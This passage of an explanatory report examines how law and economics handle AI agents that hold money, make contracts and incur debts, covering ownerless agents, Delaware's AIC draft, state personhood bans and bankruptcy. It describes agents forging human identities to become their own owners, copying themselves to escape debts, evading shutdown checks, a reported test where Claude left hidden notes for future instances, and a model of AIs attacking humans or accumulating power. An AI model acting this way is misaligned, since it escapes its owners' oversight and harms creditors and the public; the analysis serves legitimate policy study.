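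The strength of that threat depends on the chance of capture. At a tax rate of 20%, disowning the newsletter agent would save its owner $1,460 a year in tax. Openly keeping the agent would leave the owner with $8,840 of its $10,300 first-year value, so disowning it pays if the chance of losing it that year is below about 14%. For a well-encrypted agent, the chance is probably much lower.

Investigators might do better to trace the newsletter's income, because the agent's former owner gains little from the newsletter without taking some of that income. They would struggle if the agent gave its former owner services instead of money, such as answering email or improving software. Cowen considered taxing such gifts but doubted that the US tax authority could find and value them.

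### When the owner dies or loses the keys

Other owners disappear unintentionally. Hu and Fangting point out that a blockchain cannot distinguish a dead owner from an inactive one, because the owner's key never expires. An agent that pays its own costs keeps running with nobody to notice or correct its mistakes, and its behaviour may drift towards whatever earns money. They call such agents feralized, by analogy with domestic animals that have gone wild.

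To explore a remedy, Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional Ethereum standard, ERC-42424, dated 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. Succession works as follows:

1. The owner names an heir and can change the choice later.
2. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent.
3. If the heir does not claim it, verified people vote on a new owner.
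4. If too few people vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

An heir can also claim an agent whose owner has lost the keys. If the newsletter agent's owner died, a daughter named as heir could take it over, pay tax on its income or shut it down.

Hu and Fangting then looked for ways to defeat their standard, using language models to help play both attacker and defender. Criminals could take agents from living owners by bribing the people who certify deaths. They could also conceal a death and keep using the dead owner's keys. Most seriously, a contract that transfers a valuable agent when a particular person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person.

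Hu and Fangting's defences include several independent certifiers who put up deposits, a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and a delay before the transfer. These would make it harder to profit from a false report of death, but would do little about murder. Hu and Fangting regret that each defence brings back an institution that blockchains were supposed to replace, but that is hardly an objection for anyone who wants agents to have owners.

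The standard fails when an agent can pass as a person. The agent buys identity credentials on a grey market, pays people to complete biometric checks for it, and names its own wallet as its owner's heir. When the owner dies, the agent becomes its own owner. The registry still shows a verified human owner, but no one can arrange to meet them. Stricter checks make a false identity more valuable, so Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between verification and forgery never ends.

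A court could insist on that meeting. An invented owner could not attend, and the court could question and perhaps punish a hired one. But courts could not do this for millions of agents, and agents on an open blockchain need not adopt the standard, as Hu and Fangting acknowledge.

Developers could make an agent stop unless its owner confirms every month that it should continue, much like a chip permit that lapses after 30 days. Nobody would then need to prove that the owner had died. The monthly check would stop most abandoned agents, but not one that could rewrite its own code or imitate its owner's confirmation.

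### Companies with nobody in them

An AI agent cannot formally own a server, because property needs a person or a legal entity as its owner. It might, however, control a company that owns one. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, suggested using a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves:

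1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC's operating agreement commits it to do whatever a particular program decides.
3. The person withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC could then buy chips, sign contracts and sue, with the program making every decision. Bayern was writing about Bitcoin, which already let software control money in practice, and thought a memberless company would give such software a suitable legal form.

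LLC statutes may not allow the third step. The Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model for state laws, dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Fagan points out that the Act lists the rules an operating agreement cannot change, and this is not one of them, so the founder might be able to remove it. New York's statute allows 180 days or another period set in the agreement. But the Delaware Code defines an LLC as having one or more members. Matt Scherer, another legal scholar, has argued that Bayern's method does not work under LLC statutes at all.

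Others expect courts to find a way to block it, whatever the statutes allow. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) rejects this objection, including the version in which judges act out of fear that robots will take over the world. No court appears to have decided the question. A judge faced with a memberless company that had defrauded people would probably look hard for a reason to dissolve it.

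In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepted that Bayern's method works and argued that "algorithmic entities", meaning any legal entities without human controllers, greatly increase the threat from AI. Scholars disagree about whether such entities are lawful. In a newspaper article also called *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki described a scholarly consensus that anybody may lawfully put an algorithm in control of a corporation, partnership or LLC, but Scherer disputes this, and Fagan notes that American corporations need human directors and thinks the law probably prohibits entities without human managers.

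The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because an agent does not need a company with no members if it can find one member who signs the papers and never looks at them again. Delaware's definition would then cause no difficulty, though a court could still find the member. Because the US Treasury has stopped collecting reports of beneficial owners, such a company would also be less likely to attract attention. The agent would still need a bank willing to open an account for the company, unless it kept its money in cryptocurrency.

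### Delaware's company run by an agent

Delaware, the legal home of most of America's largest companies, is considering a draft bill that would let an AI agent openly run a company without directors or employees. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), this artificial intelligence company (AIC) could own property, make contracts and sue in its own name. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that the proposal is waiting for the legislature to return in January 2027.

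An AIC is almost the opposite of Bayern's company, because the draft requires it to have an owner at all times. Each AIC must have exactly one member, which cannot be another AIC. During the trial period, the member would be a Delaware company or similar entity. A registered agent, meaning a firm that accepts legal papers for the company, must hold the contact details of a human representative. The member must keep enough capital in the AIC and swear that it is technically able to terminate the AI agent. Officials could suspend the AIC or ask a court to dissolve it.

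In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Fortune, 2026), John Nay and Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, argue that a legal identity gives victims a defined target for their claims, and that a prohibition would push agent-run businesses offshore and onto anonymous networks. Nay has a commercial interest in the plan, and his company, Norm Ai, leads the project with the state. *How to Count AIs* makes a similar case for letting agents hold property that courts could take away. Some writers hope that owning property would also encourage agents to cooperate with people, since it would give them something to offer in a bargain.

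Critics think the members would benefit most, since they would not normally be liable for an AIC's debts. The law professor David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem", as WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reports. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that the plan could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

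Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank takes a position between the two, in an abstract included in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). Zucca warns that owners could split one business among many nearly empty companies at almost no cost, and that a flaw in a shared model could make all of them cause harm at once. Zucca thinks limited liability for AI entities could still work if the law combined the liabilities of companies under common control and made developers pay for defects in their models.

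Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose even limited steps. They expect almost any right for AI systems to lead to others, until people lose power to machine-run companies. They want human control of every AI system and a public register. Delaware's draft would meet part of that demand, since it requires a named member, a log of the agent's activities and an end date. They fear that after the trial, companies that profit from AICs would lobby to keep them and to loosen the conditions.

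The draft's protections also apply only to applicants who want a legal company. An agent with something to hide would not apply, and one that did apply could keep a secret wallet.

### States that deny AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. At least four states have passed laws denying it to AI, and others have considered doing so.

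| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Reserves legal personhood for human beings | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2024; court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the term "person" | Signed in April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Would deny AI personhood | Passed the House in March 2026; appears not to have become law |
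| Ohio | Would also bar AI from owning property or managing a company | In a House committee |
| Missouri | Would also bar AI from owning property or managing a company | Senate committee hearing in March 2026 |

The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists the first three laws and describes a case in which the Nonhuman Rights Project argues that Utah's law violates the separation of powers. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) records Tennessee's addition. Oklahoma's House voted 94 to 2 for its bill, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that the state had enacted almost no AI laws. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page shows that the Ohio bill is still in committee. It will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the two-year session ends.

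Legislators mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software. Tony Rost, writing in The Regulatory Review, accepts that aim but objects that the laws settle a scientific question permanently. He suggests that they expire after ten years unless legislators renew them. This would have little downside, since a legislature that still wanted the ban could keep it.

The simpler laws change very little about human control of AI agents. No state recognised AI agents as persons before these laws, and Tennessee's definition does not obviously stop a human member of an LLC from letting a program run it.

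The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI system as a manager and attributing an agent's assets to whoever was responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". This would write accession into statute, but the bill does not specify who that person is if one company developed the model, a customer launched the agent, and someone else is running it. It also has no rule for an agent when nobody can find any of them. Fagan's first possession rule would at least give such an agent a new owner, if someone could capture it.

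### Money and chips under a ban

A law can deny an agent ownership without taking away its control of money, because an agent needs only a key to use a wallet. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, wants agents to use this freedom to become people's economic equals. This freedom also limits what Ohio's bill could do.

Imagine that an agent in Ohio has a server, a bank account that someone opened for it, and two kinds of digital money.

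| Asset | What keeps other people from taking it | What a ban on ownership would change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank's records and the courts | Very little, because the account is already in a person's or company's name |
| Server | A locked building and the courts | The agent could not own it through a company it managed, or sue to recover it |
| Stablecoins | A secret key, and the issuer's willingness to honour it | A court could name the owner, and the issuer could freeze the coins |
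| Ether | A secret key | A court could name the owner, but nobody without the key could move the coins |

A ban would still have some effect on the ether. If a court ruled that the ether belonged to the person who launched the agent, that person could owe tax on it, and the agent's victims could claim it as part of that person's wealth. A person with other assets would then have good reason to stop the agent, but if no such person existed, the ruling would bind nobody.

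Chips are different because they take up space in a building that somebody controls. An agent without legal rights could pay a landlord to house its server, but it could not sue if the landlord kept the money and sold the machine. It could reduce this risk by paying a day at a time, or by renting a server from a host with a reputation to protect. A ban would therefore push agents from owning chips to renting them. Hosts could then check who was paying and shut the agents down, provided their country required it or they cared enough to do it anyway.

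## Contracts with and by AI agents

An agent that rents a server needs a contract with the host, or at least an arrangement that works like one. As of late 2026, the law treats the agent as a tool, so the person or company using it owes the rent. If no person or company is using the agent, the host has nobody to sue and must protect itself in other ways.

### Who owes the rent

Suppose a translation company's agent needs more capacity and orders an eight-chip server for 30 days at $576 a day. The host's software accepts the order, and nobody at either company reads it.

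This is a valid contract in most of the United States. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that every state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model for state laws. Section 14 of the act, reproduced in Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, allows two programs to form a contract for their parties even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or reviewed the terms. A program and a person can also form one, for example when somebody clicks a button knowing it will complete a purchase. The translation company therefore owes the host $17,280, and the host owes the company a working server.

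Electricity works the same way. The host buys power under its own contract with a utility, so the translation company owes the utility nothing. If the company ran its own server and let the agent choose an electricity supplier, the company would have to pay the bill.

Section 14 assumes that each program has a party behind it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, gives more help in finding that party. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024, is a template that has no force until a country enacts it. It contains three main rules:

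- **Validity (article 5):** a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed it.
- **Attribution (article 7):** the parties can agree on how to attribute a program's actions. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who uses the program for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.
- **Unexpected actions (article 8, optional):** one party cannot rely on an action that the other could not reasonably have expected, if the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it.

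Suppose the host's pricing software mistakenly offered the server for $5.76 a day. Article 7 would attribute the offer to the host. If the country had adopted article 8, a customer who recognised the mistake probably could not hold the host to that price.

Businesses may prefer to settle these matters in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them when the draft appeared in May.

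### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares before flying to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot suggested that he could apply for the reduced fare after buying a ticket, but another page on the airline's website contradicted this. When Moffatt sought the difference in price, Air Canada denied responsibility and argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

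A British Columbia tribunal understood Air Canada to be claiming that its chatbot was a separate legal entity and called this "a remarkable submission" (McCarthy Tétrault, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages (Thompson, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, 2024).

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation (a careless false statement), not breach of contract. Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and McCarthy Tétrault suggests that evidence of careful training and testing might have helped its defence. Under UNCITRAL's article 7, care does not affect attribution. An American appeals court took a similar approach to contracts in 1972, when it held the insurer State Farm to a policy that the company's computer had renewed.

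### Agents with nobody behind them

Attributing an AI agent's action to its principal becomes harder as their connection weakens. UNCITRAL advises courts to look for the person with the strongest link to the action. Courts can consider who deployed the program, who controls its settings and who benefits, as well as the contract's purpose and usual trade practices.

Suppose an owner launched an agent two years ago, lost the keys and forgot about it, and the agent now rents a server with its own earnings. The owner deployed the agent but no longer controls it or benefits from it. A court might still treat the rental contract as the owner's, since nobody else has a stronger link to the agent. The owner's link would be weaker if the agent launched a copy and the copy rented another server, because the owner did not deploy the copy.

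At some point, a court may find no person to whom it can attribute the order. UNCITRAL excludes the program itself, describing it as a tool with no independent will or legal personality, and the state laws that deny AI personhood support the same conclusion. The host can keep any rent it has received, and the agent can keep using the server, but neither can sue the other. The arrangement lasts only as long as both find it worthwhile or the host has some other protection.

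### Damages, reputation and deposits

People usually keep their contracts because they would be penalized for breaking them. Most of these penalties depend on finding the same party again, which is difficult if that party is an AI agent that can copy itself, take a new name or lose its memory.

| Penalty | Why it works on a person | What happens with an agent that has no principal |
|---|---|---|
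| Damages | A court can take the person's money or property | The court has no defendant, and the agent can move its money to a copy's wallet |
| Loss of reputation | A bad record follows the person's name | The agent opens an account under a new name with no record |
| Refusal to deal again | The supplier recognises the person | A copy applies, and the supplier does not recognise it |
| Loss of a deposit | The supplier already holds the money | The supplier still holds the money, and each copy needs a deposit of its own |

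Breaking a contract pays if:

G > D + I + L

Here G is the gain from cheating, D is the deposit, I is the cost of a new identity and L is the value of the lost reputation.

Suppose a host bills monthly, and a customer can use $300 of computing and disappear without paying. A company with a reputation worth $5,000 has no reason to do this. An agent that has no reputation to lose and can open a new account for $40 makes a $260 profit. An identity check that raised the cost of a new account to $240 would reduce that profit to $60. A $300 deposit would turn the profit into a $40 loss, even without an identity check.

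Reputation would matter more to agents if suppliers distrusted newcomers. If hosts charged new customers an extra $5 a day for the first 100 days, an established name would be worth up to $500, and an agent that gave up its name to gain $300 by cheating would lose money. But honest newcomers would also pay the extra charge, and an agent could sell its established name to a cheat.

If a developer erases an agent's memory after every job, the agent cannot learn from losing a deposit. The deposit still compensates the supplier, but it deters the agent only if the agent considers the loss beforehand. The erasure may also be incomplete. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) mentions a safety test in which Anthropic's Claude expected its memory to be wiped and tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself.

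### Protection without a court

Suppliers can avoid the problem of finding a customer again by settling everything before or during the service.

An agent can prepay its host, as in the x402 protocol. If it pays $576 each morning, the host never has an unpaid bill, and it doesn't matter whether the same agent returns the next day. If the host supplies nothing, the agent can lose up to $576, or $24 if it pays by the hour.

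Escrow protects both the customer and the supplier. A third party holds the customer's money and releases it to the supplier once the customer has received the service. A program on a blockchain can do this if it can verify delivery. It can check directly that a digital token was transferred, but it needs outside evidence that a server worked or a translation was good, and whoever supplies that evidence can falsify it.

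*Agent TCP/IP* (Muttoni and Zhao, 2025) describes a system of this kind for agents that sell data and creative work to one another. The seller's agent proposes licence terms, and the buyer's agent can make a counter-offer. If the licence has an upfront fee, the seller's agent waits for payment to be confirmed and checks a licence token on the blockchain before delivering anything. Muttoni and Zhao, who work for the foundation that promotes this blockchain, also hope that a "legal wrapper" around these deals will create legal personhood for agents. That seems unlikely, because a contract cannot give a program a legal status that the law denies it.

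A supplier can also reserve the right to suspend service. This right is the most useful protection for human control, because the host can then switch the machine off without a court order. The terms could allow suspension whenever a named person failed to answer a message within 24 hours. That would catch many abandoned agents, but copies at other hosts would keep running.

Prepayment and deposits can also weaken human control. A host that bills in arrears has a commercial reason to find out who its customer is, but being paid in advance removes that reason. Contracts that protect suppliers well may therefore make them more willing to serve agents without a principal. These contracts also don't protect outsiders, since the agent that sent fake invoices could still pay its host on time.

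### Registration and records

A market in which agents cannot discard their identities would need new institutions. Hadfield and Koh point out that human identity is partly a legal invention. In the fourth century BC, the Qin dynasty imposed surnames to tax and conscript people. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or ask a court to enforce a contract. Modern companies must register before they can sue or be sued, and credit-rating agencies could not work without such records.

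One option is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is responsible for everything the agent does. Damages would then be an effective remedy again, because the host could sue the registered principal. Hadfield and Koh question how far that responsibility should extend. The law rarely holds people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and ordinary agency law limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. If somebody tells an agent only to "go make $1 million", it is hard to decide which acts were within its authority.

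The alternative is to grant legal personhood to agents that hold assets a court could seize. The assets would serve as a large deposit, but only if the agent could not secretly move them elsewhere.

Either system would need records of past behaviour, and Hadfield and Koh doubt that permanent records are always best. A permanent blacklist might punish an agent for an accident. Customers might also choose only a few agents with long, favourable histories, leaving better newcomers without work. Erasing old records could help with both problems, but agents are more dangerous to a market if they can erase or falsify their own records. Hadfield and Koh cite a theoretical result by Pei that cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players who can manipulate their records, although players with moderately long lives can sometimes sustain it.

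They also suggest licensing agents for fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure, much as governments license professionals, and restricting some agents to approved platforms. A licensed agent would risk losing its license as well as its deposit. All of these measures require suppliers to refuse unregistered agents, including those that offer to pay in advance.

### When attacking first pays

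The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein favour giving capable AIs legal rights, mainly to protect people. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) is about AIs that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are roughly as capable as humans or somewhat more so. Such AIs might defeat humanity but could not be sure of succeeding. Salib and Goldstein consider today's systems too weak to qualify.

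Under present law, an AI is its developer's property. If its goals differ from the developer's, the developer has good reason to retrain or delete it, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between humans and AIs, in which each can attack or ignore the other. Attacks include shutting an AI down, so permanently cutting off its electricity would count.

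| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | AIs 1,000; humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore humans** | AIs 0; humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000; humans 3,000 |

The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter. They reflect four assumptions:

- A successful attacker gains control of resources that the loser would have used.
- Attacks are costly, because they use up weapons, destroy property and may fail.
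- Attacking is better than waiting and having to defend.
- A war in which both sides attack destroys more than an attack by one side.

If humans attack, AIs get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. AIs therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same reasoning applies to humans. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

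The conclusion depends heavily on the 5,000 that a lone attacker receives. If the war destroyed so much that the attacker got only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected peace from the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games could describe the situation. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Why they propose contract rights

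Threatening AIs with legal penalties would not help in this game, because an AI that already expects people to shut it down has little more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein consider it fragile. It requires humans to give up part of what they gain from controlling AIs. In their model, obedient AIs must receive a payoff of more than 1,000 or they will attack, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will have no reason to accept the arrangement. Both conditions can be met when the total is 5,000, but not when it is 3,999.

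A treaty in which humans and AIs each promised never to attack would be worthless, since the winner of a war could abolish the courts that enforced it. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. If an AI could not own property, anybody could take its earnings. If it could not sue for deliberate harm, people could force it into bad bargains by threatening to destroy it.

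Suppose each trade is worth 3 to each side. That is trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue indefinitely, whereas an attack ends it:

3 × 1,667 = 5,001

After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than it could have by attacking. Peace lasts only if neither side knows in advance which trade will be the last. If they knew, both would plan to attack then, and each would have a reason to attack slightly earlier.

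Even with trade, an AI in the model that expects humans to attack does better by attacking, so peace requires each side to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AIs, because giving up an advantage is a convincing sign of good intentions. They would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or unsupervised copying, which could quickly upset the balance of power.

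Agents can already do some of this trade without legal rights by paying in advance. Such rights would help most with deals that take months to complete and with protecting an agent's savings.

### AIs that accumulate resources

An AI with property rights could save its earnings and buy chips, political influence or weapons. It might keep the peace until it was strong enough to win easily, and then attack. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to reduce this danger. For example, AIs would have to report how they used their computing power and could not improve their own abilities without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

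They also argue that peace can survive a considerable shift in power. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each side could expect to get 40% of the original resources by fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If the AIs' chance of winning rose to 90%, they could expect 72% from a war and humans only 8%. A peaceful division would still be possible, but humans could get at most 28%. People could therefore lose most of their resources without a war if AIs accumulated enough power.

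Salib and Goldstein's strongest point in reply is that an AI capable of threatening humanity would probably attack sooner if it had no rights. This argument is less persuasive for an AI that people can still restrain by controlling its money and chips. Salib and Goldstein answer that such an AI could gather resources anyway, by persuading people to help it or copying itself across the internet. How easily it could do so depends on the identity checks, licences and suspension terms that suppliers apply. Where these measures work, giving the AI property rights would remove a real constraint on it.

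### What people would have to sell

Trade protects people only while they have something AIs want. People own nearly all the world's resources now, but they can sell each one only once. In the long run, they would have to sell their labour to AIs that might do every job better.

Salib and Goldstein reply with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. She does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use every chip for work it valued more.

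Whether an AI would keep people alive to do its maintenance depends on what it is short of. People do not need AI chips to live, so an AI that lacks chips can keep them alive without using up chips. People do need energy, so an AI that lacked energy would do the maintenance itself if it could do so with less energy than people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. Robots that could maintain servers without using much computing power would also reduce the value of human labour.

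### AIs that do not value later trade

The calculation of 1,667 trades gives a distant trade the same value as an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. That understates the problem. If each trade is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, the total value of endless trade is:

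3 ÷ *d*

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by at most about 20% a year. With one trade a week, the limit would be about 3%. An AI that discounted the future more than this would prefer to attack, however many trades lay ahead. More valuable trades would raise the limit. At 30 per trade, *d* could be as high as 0.6%.

The risk of being shut down, like impatience, makes future trades worth less to an AI. If it has a 0.1% chance of stopping permanently before each new trade, it can expect about 1,000 trades worth 3,000 in total, which is less than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. The right to sue would discourage people from deliberately destroying the AI, but would not oblige anyone to keep hosting it after its money ran out.

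An AI may also lack the stable, long-term goals that the model assumes. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models behaved like the consistent decision-makers in economics textbooks, and later work that questioned whether the language models' preferences were stable. An agent whose only goal is to finish a job by Friday has no reason to value a trade the following Monday, even if the law lets it keep the proceeds.

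## Debt, liability and bankruptcy

A host that gives a customer credit can sue over an unpaid bill, but winning is worth little if the customer has no money. Bankruptcy law stops creditors from competing to seize the debtor's property, gathers their claims in one court and divides what is left among them. People also call an agent bankrupt when its wallet is empty, but running out of money doesn't by itself start a court case or settle any debts.

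### What bankruptcy does for people and companies

The simplest kind of American bankruptcy is chapter 7. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Montana explains that a trustee sells any property the law does not let the debtor keep and pays the creditors from the proceeds. A person can then receive a discharge, which ends the duty to pay certain debts, according to U.S. Courts' *Discharge in Bankruptcy*. A company gets no discharge. Once the trustee has sold its property and distributed the money, it "simply ceases to live", as the American Bankruptcy Institute puts it. Under chapter 11, a company can instead keep trading while it reorganises its debts.

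Suppose the translation company whose agent rented a server for $17,280 fails with total debts of $200,000, and its property sells for $60,000. If all the creditors rank equally and the process costs nothing, each receives 30 cents per dollar owed. The server's host gets $5,184 and loses the other $12,096.

### The agent as property

Section 109 of the Bankruptcy Code, in the U.S. Code's *Who may be a debtor* (2011), limits bankruptcy to municipalities and to persons who live in the United States or have a domicile, a place of business or property there. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, "person" includes individuals, partnerships and corporations, and "corporation" includes business trusts and unincorporated companies. The word "includes" could allow a few other entities, but a program without legal personhood is very unlikely to qualify. A company that lets a program make all its decisions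 could probably go bankrupt, as could the companies in Delaware's draft bill. The company would then be the debtor and the agent one of its assets.

A trustee could sell the agent's program, its customer list and any digital money whose key the trustee could obtain, but could sell the weights only if the company owned them. An agent that queries a private model might fetch very little, since it consists mostly of a small program and some accounts that the platforms may refuse to transfer. A trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, so the agent would normally go to the highest bidder, even if another bidder would run it more carefully.

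If nobody wants the agent, the trustee can abandon it, as section 554 allows for property that is worthless or a burden. Abandoning the agent does not switch it off. If it has its own wallet and the company then dissolves, the agent is left without an owner. In *Midlantic* (1986), a case about contaminated waste oil, the US Supreme Court held that a trustee could not abandon property in breach of laws that protect the public from identified hazards. A court could apply that decision to an agent if a law required owners to shut dangerous agents down before giving them up.

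### Whether bankruptcy could keep an agent supplied

Two parts of the Bankruptcy Code (Title 11 of the U.S. Code) restrain suppliers and could hinder a cut-off. Section 362, the automatic stay, takes effect as soon as a bankruptcy case is filed. It bars creditors from collecting debts that arose before the filing and from taking possession or control of the debtor's property.

The host in the example could not seize a server that the translation company owned. It might not be able to switch off a rented one either, because the rental contract can be the debtor's property, and ending it may count as taking control of that property. The host could ask the court to lift the stay, but the agent might keep running in the meantime.

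Section 366 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code (Title 11) bars a utility from refusing or ending service solely because a customer has filed for bankruptcy or has not paid an earlier bill. The customer must provide security for future bills, generally within 20 days, or within 30 days of filing under chapter 11. The security can be a deposit, a surety bond or prepayment, and a court can change the amount.

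For a large data centre, 30 days is a lot of electricity. A 260 MW site at full load, paying $0.08 per kWh, would use:

260,000 kW × 24 hours × $0.08 = $499,200 a day, or about $15 million in 30 days

The utility might therefore have to supply an insolvent owner with millions of dollars' worth of power while they argued about a deposit.

Cloud companies probably do not count as utilities under section 366. The Senate report on the section describes suppliers with a special position, such as a local electricity monopoly that the debtor cannot easily replace. This is close to Emerson's test of dependence, since both depend on whether the customer has an alternative. A company with one cloud host could usually find another. The company would have a better argument if its agent worked with only one developer's model, but courts would have to stretch the word "utility" to cover an AI developer.

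Bankruptcy law gives an agent little protection from a government. Section 366 covers only cut-offs made solely because of the bankruptcy or an old debt, so a utility could still disconnect the site in a grid emergency. The automatic stay does not stop criminal cases, and it has an exception for governments using their "police and regulatory power". According to Gatti (2024), courts generally let a government proceed under this exception if it is carrying out public policy, but not if it is protecting its own financial interests. A government can obtain a fine under the exception but cannot collect it while the stay lasts.

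In 2025 a federal court in Pennsylvania considered the regulatory exception to bankruptcy's automatic stay in a case about Black Diamond Energy of Delaware. *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions* (Kotler and Heaton, 2026) concludes from the case that the stay does not block enforcement actions meant to protect safety. Older cases in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* support the same conclusion, including one in which a court upheld the aviation regulator's decision to revoke a bankrupt airline's operating certificate. The Department's manual, now archived, warned agencies to ask the bankruptcy court before taking control of a debtor's property, because the exception did not then cover the part of the stay that bars such control. Section 362 now extends the exception to that part.

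A bankruptcy court can still pause a regulator's case by a separate order. In 1988 one court paused a claim for penalties, partly because the debtors were unlikely to repeat their conduct. A judge would have much less reason to protect an agent that was still attacking other people's systems.

Bankruptcy is more likely to delay a private supplier than a regulator, and it helps an agent only through its owner. An agent without an owner cannot file for bankruptcy, so no automatic stay prevents its host from cutting off service as soon as the agent misses a payment.

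### Running out of money without an owner

An ownerless agent stops when it cannot pay for compute, regardless of how much it owes. Suppose the small freelance agent from the break-even example earns $40 a day, spends $36 and holds $1,000. It then destroys a client's records by mistake, causing $50,000 of damage. A company in that position would be insolvent because its debts would exceed its assets. The agent still earns $4 a day more than it spends, so it can keep running.

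An AI agent that runs out of money may stop only until somebody refills its wallet, which Hu and Fangting imagine happening decades later. A host can shut the agent down permanently by deleting the files of customers who don't pay, but only if no backup exists elsewhere.

The agent can also leave its debt behind by copying itself. It spends $40 of its $1,000 on setting up a copy and sends the copy the remaining $960. The original then stops running, with no money and a debt of $50,000. The copy has the same skills and memory but has never dealt with the client.

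People do something similar with companies. Limited liability means that shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so somebody can put $1,000 into a company, let it run up $50,000 of debts and start another. If the owner moved the money out first, a trustee can ask a court to reverse the transfer. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owner pay. Both remedies work only if the court can find the owner or the new company, and a copy of an agent may be identifiable only as an anonymous wallet in another country.

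A failed company also loses things its owner would like to keep, such as trained staff, equipment and a known name, while the copied agent loses only the name. The copy gets something like a bankruptcy discharge, but it keeps the money, whereas a person has to give up property to receive a discharge.

### Why an agent with little money takes too little care

Being able to walk away from a debt also affects what an agent does before any harm occurs. Lawyers call somebody judgment-proof if they cannot pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that such a person treats any liability above their assets as equal to their assets. Somebody with $30,000 in assets has the same reason to avoid a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one.

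In Shavell's model, society's cost is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

Here *x* is spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident given that care, and *h* is the harm. A person with assets *y* considers a different total:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*y*, *h*)

The term min(*y*, *h*) means whichever is smaller, the person's assets or the harm.

Imagine an agent that maintains a client's payment system for a year. A serious mistake would do $1 million of harm, and the chance of one is 10%. Testing every change on a copy of the system would cost $30,000 and cut the chance to 5%. The agent has $200,000.

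| | Without testing | With testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of testing | $0 | $30,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $50,000 |
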